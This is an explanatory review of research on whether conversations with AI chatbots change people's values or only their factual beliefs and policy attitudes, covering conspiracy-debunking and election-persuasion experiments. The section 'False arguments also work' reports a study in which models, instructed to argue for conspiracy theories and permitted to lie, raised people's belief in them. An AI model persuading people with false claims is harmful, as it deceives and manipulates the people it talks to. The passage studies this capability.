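# Does AI persuasion change people's deep values, or only their factual beliefs and policy attitudes?

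## Values, attitudes and beliefs, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to change what people think, feel or do. Researchers study it by having people converse with a model and comparing their answers before and after. Some effects are well documented. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier work in which long conversations with a model durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories, and messages written by a model durably changed political views. The first experiments to test whether such conversations also change people's values, the goals they care about across many situations, appeared only in 2026.

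A shift in support for a policy does not show whether people's values have changed, because people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, give the example of American opinion on deportation. Citizens who think that unauthorized immigrants are likely to be criminals tend to favour deporting them, while those who think that immigrants only take badly paid jobs nobody else fills tend to oppose it. Someone who moves from the first belief to the second may turn against deportation while caring as much about safety as before. A pollster who recorded only support for deportation would see a large change but could not tell what caused it.

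### One person's view of a carbon tax

A carbon tax is a charge on fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release when burned. Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on one, and a nurse who drives forty miles to work intends to vote against it.

Her *factual beliefs* are what she takes to be true about the world, such as that the tax will cut emissions and that it will leave families like hers poorer. Evidence can count for or against both beliefs. Her *attitude* is how favourably she regards a particular thing, in this case the tax. She might rate the tax −2 on a scale from −5 to +5.

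A *value* is broader. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. The nurse's concern for her family's security affects her view of the tax, but also which job she takes and where she lives. Psychologists often class values as a kind of belief. Schwartz's overview *Basic Human Values* describes them as beliefs, tied to emotion, about which goals are desirable, which distinguishes them from beliefs about what a tax will do to fuel prices. According to Schwartz, people also rank their values by importance. The ranking a person reports at a given moment makes up their *value priorities*.

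A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake. The term comes from the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose theory Steinert (2023) summarizes in *Psychology and Value*. Rokeach divided values into terminal ones, which are desirable end states such as self-respect and pleasure, and instrumental ones, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. He thought everybody has the same thirty-six values, eighteen of each sort, and that people differ only in how they rank them. Respondents to his survey ranked each set of eighteen by importance, according to the encyclopedia entry *Values Theory and Research*.

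Freedom is one of Rokeach's terminal values, but the nurse may not value it for its own sake. She may value it mainly because it lets her look after her children. To find out, we have to keep asking her why something matters. Cheap fuel matters to her because of the household budget, and the budget matters because of her children's security. If she can give no further reason why their security matters, it is a terminal value for her, and cheap fuel is a means to it.

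Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, built on Rokeach's work and arranged values in a circle, with nineteen values in the 2012 version. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so one decision can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For instance, defying an authority expresses self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Schwartz and his co-authors gather the values into four higher-order groups, which the carbon tax can illustrate.

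| Higher-order group | Values | A concern it might bring to the carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation | Deciding for oneself how to travel |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power through dominance, power through resources | Keeping control of one's own money |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity toward other people | A predictable household budget |
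| Self-transcendence | Dependability, caring, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance | A livable climate, fairness to the poor |

Of the remaining three values, hedonism is on the border between openness and self-enhancement, humility between conservation and self-transcendence, and "face" (keeping up one's public image) between power and security.

To measure the nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues wrote fifty-seven short portraits, three for each value. Each portrait describes a person's goals or wishes, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, most commonly on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researchers infer the respondents' values from these ratings. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinction between the nineteen values and, for the most part, their order. The position of protecting nature,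 the value closest to climate policy, is less certain, because it swapped places with benevolence in more than half of the samples that completed an earlier questionnaire.

Two people can hold the same attitude equally strongly but differ in how willing they are to compromise on it. Linda Skitka, an American psychologist, studies this as moral conviction, a person's sense that an attitude reflects their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from preference and convention in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*. The nurse may dislike the tax as a matter of preference, much as she dislikes a cold morning, or oppose it by convention, because everyone she works with does. Her −2 expresses a *moral commitment*, a position she treats as binding and will not readily compromise on, only if she thinks it is plainly wrong to charge poor people for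 driving to work.

Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs or convictions, usually with five answers from "not at all" to "very much". People who score high tend to regard their position as a plain fact (the correlation is 0.50 in a pooled analysis covering 21 issues) and as valid everywhere (0.44). They yield less to majority opinion and compromise less in bargaining games about political issues. Skitka and colleagues insist that no issue is moral in itself, since some people hold even their views on abortion as a mere preference. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a conversation about abortion involved a moral conviction, or that one about fuel duty did not. A *moral judgement* is narrower, because it is a verdict that a particular act, such as a neighbour dodging the tax, is right or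 wrong.

Finally, *identity* covers the groups, roles and convictions people use to define themselves. The nurse may think of herself as a mother, a country person and a trade unionist. According to Steinert, Rokeach pictured personality as a set of rings, with beliefs about oneself at the core, values next, and attitudes and beliefs about the world further out. He regarded the ranking of values as a crucial part of identity, and he expected a change near the core to spread more widely than one at the edge. If the nurse revises her estimate of what the tax will cost her, she may change only her vote, but if she comes to see herself as an environmentalist, her views on flying, meat and her own party could all change too.

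### How a changed belief moves an attitude

Psychologists have a simple formula for the link between beliefs and attitudes, the expectancy-value model. Ajzen (2015), in *Consumer attitudes and behavior*, writes it as

A ∝ Σ bᵢeᵢ

where A is the attitude toward doing something, bᵢ is the strength of the belief that doing it will have consequence i (a subjective probability between 0 and 1), and eᵢ is how good or bad the person considers that consequence. One multiplies the two for each consequence and adds up the products. The attitude is proportional to the total. Strictly, the formula applies to an attitude toward an act, so the nurse's act here is voting for the tax. Suppose that three consequences come to her mind, and that she rates each from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good).

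| Consequence | Evaluation | Belief before | Product before | Belief after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions fall | +4 | 0.7 | +2.8 | 0.7 | +2.8 |
| Families like hers end up poorer | −5 | 0.8 | −4.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Some local firms lose business | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | −2.0 | | +1.0 |

Between the two readings, she talked to a chatbot and learned that the government would pay the revenue back in equal shares, so most households on her income would receive more than they paid. One of her beliefs drops from 0.8 to 0.2, which raises her total by three points, from below zero to above it. She has gone from opposing the policy to mildly supporting it. The evaluation column is unchanged, and she dreads poverty for her family as much as before.

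The total would also rise by three points if her beliefs all stayed the same but she minded the poverty of families like hers far less, rating it −1.25 instead of −5. The middle product would then be 0.8 × −1.25 = −1.0, and the total would again be +1.0. The change here is in how much she cares about something. A researcher who asked her only how she felt about voting for the tax would get the same two answers in both cases.

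A conversation can also change an attitude by adding a line to the table. Ajzen assumes that only the few beliefs that come readily to mind shape an attitude at any moment. The chatbot might remind the nurse that less traffic would mean cleaner air around her hospital. If she rates cleaner air at +3 and her belief that less traffic would bring it at 0.5, her total rises by 1.5, although she has given up no belief or value. The model requires only that people's attitudes follow from their beliefs. The beliefs need not be sensible, and people need not do these sums in their heads.

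The evaluations in the middle of the formula are not themselves values. The nurse's −5 depends on her concern for security and on her further beliefs about what being poorer would lead to. Ajzen puts "life values" among the background factors that affect what people do only indirectly, through their beliefs. Some evidence suggests that values do influence beliefs. Schwartz and colleagues report a survey study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who placed more value on the stability of society were also more inclined to think that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety made no difference. This correlation cannot show which came first. It does mean that a belief that looks purely factual may partly depend on a person's values, and that the columns of the table are less independent than the table suggests.

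### How an experiment measures persuasion

In a typical experiment on the carbon tax, several hundred or several thousand participants first rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100, which gives a baseline. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups, so in a large sample the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. One group talks for a few minutes with a language model instructed to argue for the tax. The control group talks with a model for the same time about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the tax again, and some weeks later the researchers invite both groups back for a follow-up.

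The control conversation is there because people's answers drift for many reasons, including being asked the same question twice. If support rises from 40 to 49 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 43 in the control group, three of the nine points were not caused by the arguments. The *persuasion effect* is the difference between the groups, 49 − 43 = 6 *percentage points*. Differences between two percentages are also measured in percentage points. If 45 per cent of one group and 51 per cent of another would vote for the tax, the gap is six percentage points, although the second figure is about 13 per cent larger than the first. If the persuasion effect has shrunk from six points to four at the follow-up, *retention* is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67 per cent.

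Percentage points can't be used to compare studies that use different scales, so researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around their average. The result is called *Cohen's d*. With a standard deviation of 24, the six-point effect gives d = 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. If the participants' views had been more similar to begin with, with a standard deviation of 12, the same effect would give d = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Percentage points and d both describe averages, so a six-point effect may mean that everyone moved by six points, or that one person in ten moved by sixty and the rest didn't move.

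The meaning of an effect depends a good deal on the choice of control group. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues on moral judgements in which the control group had a neutral chat. The result therefore compares directed persuasion with an unrelated conversation, and cannot show what happens when a model discusses a dilemma with someone without taking a side.

Rahman and colleagues designed their study around that second situation and measured value priorities, whereas most earlier work had measured opinions. Two hundred American adults read three real dilemmas, wrote advice for the person facing each one, and filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma, some of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions named no values and ruled out recommendations. The control group read a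 fixed text of considerations that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output. No participant had AI help with the third dilemma, which served as the follow-up.

Participants who had conversed with the AI put more weight on values with a personal focus than those who had only read AI-written text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, or 0.37 to 0.51 on a measure similar to Cohen's d, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 points. By the next dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared. Because both groups read AI-written text, the comparison measures what conversing adds to reading. It does not show whether reading alone had already changed the readers' values.

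Random assignment does not remove every distortion. A participant who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a carbon tax can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and may give a higher rating to please them. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. A control group that chatted about something else has no such hint, so the effect raises ratings only in the treatment group and looks like persuasion.

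### Three views

Researchers and theorists interpret the evidence in three ways. One view is that conversations with AI change factual beliefs and the attitudes that rest on them, but not values. A second is that AI can change values directly, even in a short exchange and when nobody has set it up to persuade. A third is that deep change comes through relationships and takes time, so we shouldn't expect it from a single conversation with a stranger, whether human or AI.

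## The case that AI corrects factual beliefs: conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change factual beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists have thought that evidence almost never changes belief in these theories. In their view, the belief satisfies a need for control, certainty or security, or ties a person to a group, so believers have a motive to dismiss contrary facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed the simpler explanation that nobody had yet shown these believers good enough evidence.

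Costello, Pennycook and Rand think many conspiracy believers are fairly reasonable people with bad information. They give an example in an article for *MIT Technology Review*, which a Slovenian magazine ran in translation as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote* (roughly, "How to Break Down Conspiracy Theories"). People who doubt the official account of the September 11 attacks often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, but then cites a figure that few people would know offhand. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction, burning jet fuel gets hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down such a tower.

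Committed believers often know their subject better than the sceptics they argue with, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons. A leaflet that rebuts the theory in general may not address either person's reasons. A language model has wide knowledge and can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. Earlier attempts to weaken conspiracy beliefs had a modest average effect of 0.16 on a measure similar to Cohen's d. However, those studies mostly had other aims, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

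### A conversation fitted to the believer

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran the first of their two main experiments in January 2024, with Americans recruited online to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had first convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and leaned toward believing it.

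A computer assigned 60 per cent of them to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received the person's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue persuasively against the theory. The other 40 per cent talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated their sentence again.

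In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed its theory than in the control group, a Cohen's d of 1.15. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, with a d of 0.79. Participants in the first experiment had rated a list of fifteen well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have influenced what they named, so the researchers left the list out of the second. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from submitting answers written by a chatbot. A smaller supplementary study, with less attentive respondents from another supplier, found a drop of 11 points.

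The "20 per cent" in most accounts of this research is a proportional fall in belief, 21.4 per cent in the first experiment and 19.4 per cent in the second. This implies that the average believer's rating in the first experiment fell from roughly 82 to roughly 65. On the scale participants saw, 75 meant "probably true" and 50 meant "uncertain", so the average believer still leaned toward the theory afterwards. About 27 per cent of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, against 2.4 per cent of the control group. Science News also reported, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed. About a quarter of those who discussed their theory can fairly be described as corrected, and the conversation introduced some doubt for many of the rest.

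When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not, on average, risen again. About 14 per cent of participants did not return. Even if all of them had gone back to their original level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its initial size.

The researchers also asked how important the theory was to a person's beliefs or understanding of the world, which was their closest measure of whether it formed part of the person's identity. The more important the theory, the smaller the effect. Among people who gave the highest rating, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. Using a second statistical method, which they applied after seeing the data, the researchers estimated the typical effect for this group at 9.7 points. Beliefs close to the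 centre of a person's outlook therefore changed, but less than others, which broadly fits Rokeach's picture of personality as a set of rings. People who trusted institutions and AI more also changed their minds more. The experiments did not include the most committed believers, such as people who attend meetings of conspiracy groups, and the researchers do not claim that their results extend to them.

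### Did the participants mean what they said?

People who take online surveys for money sometimes profess beliefs they don't hold, as a joke or to show which political side they are on. Because participants are randomly assigned, the presence of these people cannot by itself create a difference between the groups. But if someone stops pretending once the AI argues back, they will give a lower rating the second time, and the researchers will record a change of belief that never happened.

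This suspicion has some support, because about 72 per cent of the people who completed the opening questions in the first experiment endorsed a conspiracy theory, while earlier estimates for the American public went up to 50 per cent. The share was still 65 per cent in the second experiment, which did not include the list of theories. However, participants had to write out their theory and their evidence for it, which is a lot of work for someone who is joking. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 157 people who supplied no genuine theory but still let them finish the survey, so nobody had to invent a belief to complete it. Anyone joking would also have had to rate their belief similarly low two months later.

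Another check comes from the 1.2 per cent of participants who named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of experiments on mind control. Their belief did not fall, as it should have if participants were simply telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The estimate is very rough because the group is so small, but it differs clearly from the effect on the other participants. The result also fits with the accuracy of the model's claims. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and rated 127 true and one misleading.

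None of this rules out insincerity or a demand effect entirely. It makes it hard to explain the whole result that way.

### The correction of 2026

In February 2026 the article won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The published analysis had not applied the rules for screening participants as the manuscript described, and an error in the code that merged the data had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The authors had reported the faults to the journal themselves after learning that some of their numbers were hard to reproduce. Costello said that none of the findings would change, according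 to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The original article counted 2,190 believers. The corrected data contain 2,094 (748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second), of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The researchers still report that belief fell by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted two months and extended to other conspiracy theories. The effects given in points above come from the 2024 manuscript, so the corrected values may differ somewhat.

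The authors did these recalculations themselves. Dollman (2025) independently reanalysed the 2024 data in *Debunkbot Analysis* and praised the method as an important advance, but that was twenty months before the correction, and any faults in the original data would also affect a reanalysis. New experiments are a better check. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, though the article gives no figures for them.

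A Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), also found that chatbots lowered belief in conspiracy theories about health. Their paper, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that this happened even though people saw the chatbots as AI. Most of the other follow-up studies share authors with the original. One of these, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that conversations tailored to each person's belief reduced election denial. These studies show that the effect extends to other topics, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on who runs the experiment.

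### Other messengers and newer theories

People might change their minds when talking to a chatbot because they think a machine has no political side, or because they aren't embarrassed to admit a mistake to one. If so, the same arguments should be less persuasive coming from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and they made the model speak in a more human way in half of the conversations.

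Neither change made a detectable difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by about 5. Every participant heard arguments against their own belief, so these are before-and-after changes, not strictly persuasion effects. The disguise was imperfect. Of the people who were told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later wrote as if they had talked to a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group, although the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

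Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts are what persuade people, regardless of who seems to present them. This agrees with the original explanation, which *Just the facts* examines more closely in an experiment with eight versions of the dialogue.

But facts are scarce in the first days after an event, so researchers tested their chatbot, now called DebunkBot, on conspiracy theories about two events that were still in the news: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some Democrats thought the attempt on Trump was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an early report on the Trump experiment.

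The two experiments involved 1,514 Americans who held a conspiracy theory about one of the events, according to New Atlas's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. One group discussed the theory with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds, a second read a sheet of fifteen facts with references, and a third talked to the AI about cats and dogs. Discussing the theory with the AI lowered confidence in it by about seven points compared with the control group, roughly half the effect found in the 2024 experiments. These conversations were five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet.

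When little was known about an event, the model's replies included warnings against jumping to conclusions and requests that people question their own evidence. The replies relied more on facts once more were available. So a chatbot can weaken a belief without proving it false, by persuading someone that they don't yet have grounds for it. This changes what the person believes, or how sure they are of it, without requiring them to want anything different.

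### False arguments also work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ended their 2024 article hopeful about human reasoning, because it seemed that a strong enough argument could reach almost anyone. A later paper by the same three researchers and six others, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), complicates this. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans across four experiments and had them talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others, and they allowed it to lie.

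The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. Some differences favoured the truth, though. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. The models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told them to use only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

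These participants were undecided, unlike the 2024 participants, who already believed a conspiracy theory, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, people evidently respond to what looks like good evidence, and they cannot always tell whether it is. Whether AI *corrects* beliefs therefore depends on what its operators instruct it to do. The results strengthen the claim that AI *changes* beliefs, because participants moved toward whichever view the supposed facts supported. If their psychological needs had determined what they believed, it is hard to see why the same kind of conversation moved them so easily in both directions.

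### A new worldview, or less trust in one kind of claim?

Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy theories, welcomed the 2024 experiment but did not accept that it refutes the psychological explanations. He told Science News that a conspiracy theory is like junk food ("You eat it, but you're still hungry") and that the longings that first drew people to these theories are still there.

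Costello and colleagues cannot refute this directly, because they report beliefs and intentions, not needs. They grant that needs and motives may play some part. But Sutton's comparison suggests a test. If people give up one theory and the need remains, they should turn to others, so belief in other conspiracy theories should hold steady or rise.

In the first experiment, all participants rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these theories, excluding the one a person had discussed, fell by 3.1 points in the group that argued with the AI and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the AI group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

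The drop was larger for theories that a participant had believed at the outset, at 9.4 points against 3.3 in the control group. Some drop in the control group is expected when researchers select only ratings above 50, because some of those ratings are high by chance and come down when people answer again. The conversation caused the remaining drop of about six points, roughly a third of its effect on the theory under discussion.

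This result counts against the idea that people just swap one theory for another, at least over two months. It does not show that their underlying needs, such as certainty and control, have changed. If Sutton is right that these needs persist, his objection supports the view that AI changes beliefs but not deeper motives. For example, someone may stop believing that the government staged an attack but still want certainty and control as much as before.

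The authors describe the spillover as a change in a "broader conspiratorial worldview", but participants may only have become warier of one kind of claim. Someone who learns that the odd shadows in the Moon landing photographs have an ordinary explanation may expect one the next time he hears about an odd detail, perhaps in a photograph of a shooting. He has learned something about how such arguments tend to turn out, and he need not think better of the government or care about anything new. Alternatively, a person who has just conceded one theory may rate the others as less likely to look consistent, although that motive should be weaker after two months.

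The experiment on the attempt to kill Trump offers a harder test, because a second attempt followed two months later and the researchers went back to their participants to ask about it. According to New Atlas, those who had talked with DebunkBot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from the public. Halving the odds of a common belief reduces its likelihood by less than half. If 60 per cent of the other participants expected a cover-up (odds of 3 to 2), about 43 per cent of those who had talked with DebunkBot would have expected one (odds of 3 to 4). Nobody had argued with these people about the second attempt, so they must have carried something over from the first conversation.

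They may have carried over a general trust in the authorities or a habit of waiting for evidence. The habit seems more likely from the transcripts, in which the model often urged caution. The two events were also very similar, with the same target and much the same rumours. A similar follow-up to the experiment on Kirk's killing gave less conclusive results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the Trump finding.

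The participants' plans are also consistent with a change in factual beliefs alone. In the second experiment of the 2024 study, people who had discussed their theory with the AI were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Someone who had only stopped believing the theory would do the same. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but few had planned to join one before the discussion.

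A worldview normally includes feelings about people as well as claims about events. Antisemitic conspiracy theories, for example, have helped sustain hostility toward Jews for centuries. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested conversations about these theories. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. The conversations durably reduced belief in the theories, and participants also came to regard Jews more favourably.

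Here a conversation about facts changed an attitude toward a group of people. The expectancy-value model can explain this, because someone who no longer thinks that Jews secretly control the banks has one less reason to dislike them. A person might also become more favourable because they had come to care more about tolerance, one of Schwartz's values. As with the nurse and the carbon tax, the rating alone doesn't show which of these happened. The change of belief is the more likely cause, since the conversations were designed to refute factual claims.

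## The case that AI shifts political attitudes but not values

AI may change people's votes without changing their values, because voters can keep the same goals and revise their opinion of which candidate or policy will serve them. Still, a changed vote could reflect more than a changed factual belief. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory has changed their mind about what happened, while switching candidates can mean going against a party, a family and a long-held idea of what the country needs. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this question, from three national elections and a referendum in Massachusetts.

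### Three elections

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from Kamala Harris (0) to Donald Trump (100). They also named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and explained why. A computer then assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot had access to what the person had written, could search the internet, and had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts. Each conversation lasted three rounds and took about eight minutes.

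Afterwards, the two groups' ratings differed by 2.9 points. The chatbots had pushed the groups in opposite directions, and no group had a neutral conversation, so the effect of one chatbot alone would be roughly half that gap. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,530 Canadians choosing between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and with 2,118 Poles choosing between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. The gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, and each chatbot moved its audience by about five points.

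*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One referee doubted that two or three points on the rating scale would matter in a real election, and another observed that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. In a signed report, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu objected to the scale itself, because a rating of 50 could mean that a person likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care.

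The authors replied that they had also asked people how they would vote that day, with a third party and abstention among the options. The pro-Harris group was 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than the pro-Trump group. The gap was 8.4 points for Carney and 9.5 for Trzaskowski. They conceded that people who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI may be easier to persuade than voters in general. They had no evidence on actual votes because they had debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it.

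Participants may also have changed their answers to please the researchers, which is known as a demand effect. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, however, the researchers told participants in the American experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Those participants would still have noticed that a chatbot that kept praising Trump was trying to persuade them. But if a demand effect were the main cause, it is hard to see why attitudes would have shifted three times as much among Canadians and Poles as among Americans.

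### Why Americans moved less

Lin and his co-authors suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. The expectancy-value model predicts the same result. A voter who has followed Trump for nine years has many beliefs about him and holds most of them firmly. A chatbot that changes one of them barely shifts the voter's overall opinion, whereas the same change could reverse an opinion that rests on two or three beliefs.

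Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, which moved them by only about two points, while discussing policy moved the others by nearly four. The Canadians and Poles all discussed policy. Many Americans also started at 0 or 100 and could move in only one direction. Since researchers can't randomly assign people to countries, the comparison cannot separate the effect of familiarity with the candidates from that of the strength of party loyalty, which is closer to identity.

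The Massachusetts experiment is a better guide, because it took place in the United States shortly before the same election. Question 4 on the state's ballot proposed to legalize and regulate certain psychedelic drugs, and few voters had probably thought about it for long. The researchers divided 501 residents by their initial support. Strong opponents (below 20 on a 0–100 scale) talked to either a chatbot that argued for the measure or a control chatbot. Strong supporters (above 80) talked to either a chatbot that argued against it or a control, and everyone in between talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers also asked participants about related drug policies.

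| Attitude, in points on a 0–100 scale | Strong opponents: "yes" chatbot minus control | People in between: "yes" chatbot minus "no" chatbot | Strong supporters: "no" chatbot minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 4 | +14.8 | +22.7 | −5.6 |
| Legalizing psychedelics | +17.2 | +16.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalizing drugs in general | (+7.6) | +8.9 | (−4.1) |
| Legalizing synthetic drugs | (+3.1) | +5.3 | (−3.0) |
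| Legalizing cannabis | (−1.3) | (+2.6) | (+1.7) |
| State or federal control of drug law | (+0.8) | (0.0) | (−1.2) |

Brackets mark differences that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The middle column compares two opposing chatbots, as the election experiments did. Its 22.7-point difference is nearly eight times the American election effect, which somewhat overstates the contrast because the column excludes everyone with an extreme view. Still, the strong opponents moved 14.8 points relative to a control group, though that comparison included only 99 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

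The effect was smaller on questions less closely related to the one under discussion. If the chatbot had made people care more about the freedom to decide for themselves, which is part of the value Schwartz calls self-direction, their support for legal cannabis should also have risen, but it did not rise detectably. If they had only learned something about psychedelics, they would have no reason to change their view of cannabis. This explanation also fits the increase on the question about drugs in general, since psychedelics are drugs and someone who wants to legalize one more kind will give a higher answer.

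Cannabis is an imperfect test, however, because Massachusetts had legalized it by referendum in 2016, and most residents probably had a settled opinion that a small change in their values would not have moved. The shift on synthetic drugs among people in the middle is harder to explain by facts about psychedelics alone. These people may have changed a factual belief, by concluding that the dangers of illegal drugs are exaggerated, or a value, by coming to mind those dangers less.

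The experiments show that AI influences opinions more easily on unfamiliar questions. They do not establish that it moves shallow attitudes and leaves deep ones alone, because the same pattern would also appear if AI simply moved opinions that people had not yet thought through. A question about psychedelics can engage a person's concern for safety, tradition or freedom as strongly as a presidential election does, but without the years of prior argument.

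### A chatbot without facts

If political persuasion works by changing beliefs, it should weaken when a chatbot can't use facts. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. One compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a gardener. Under these instructions, the gap between the two sides' audiences fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

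A referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also ruled out critical thinking, and asked what a message without facts could look like. The supplement now includes examples, and the referee was satisfied. The objection still limits what one can conclude, because the instruction removed reasoning as well as facts and may have made the messages worse in other ways. Some factual claims also remained in the messages. For example, the one about the captain said Carney had a proven track record.

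With that reservation, facts and reasoning account for more than half of the effect in Canada and about three-quarters in Poland. A study of some 77,000 people also found that factual claims made chatbots more persuasive. Lin and his co-authors found no association between the accuracy of claims and their persuasiveness, and the chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris.

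### Six weeks later

The researchers contacted the American participants again 30 to 63 days after the conversation (41 on average), and 84 per cent responded. In a new comparison of the two groups, the effect on candidate preference was about three-quarters of a point, 26 per cent of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

The researchers had planned a different analysis, which tested how well each person's change from before the conversation to just after it predicted their change from before the conversation to the follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean the immediate change had lasted in full, and 0 would mean it had vanished. They obtained 0.34, or 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original view.

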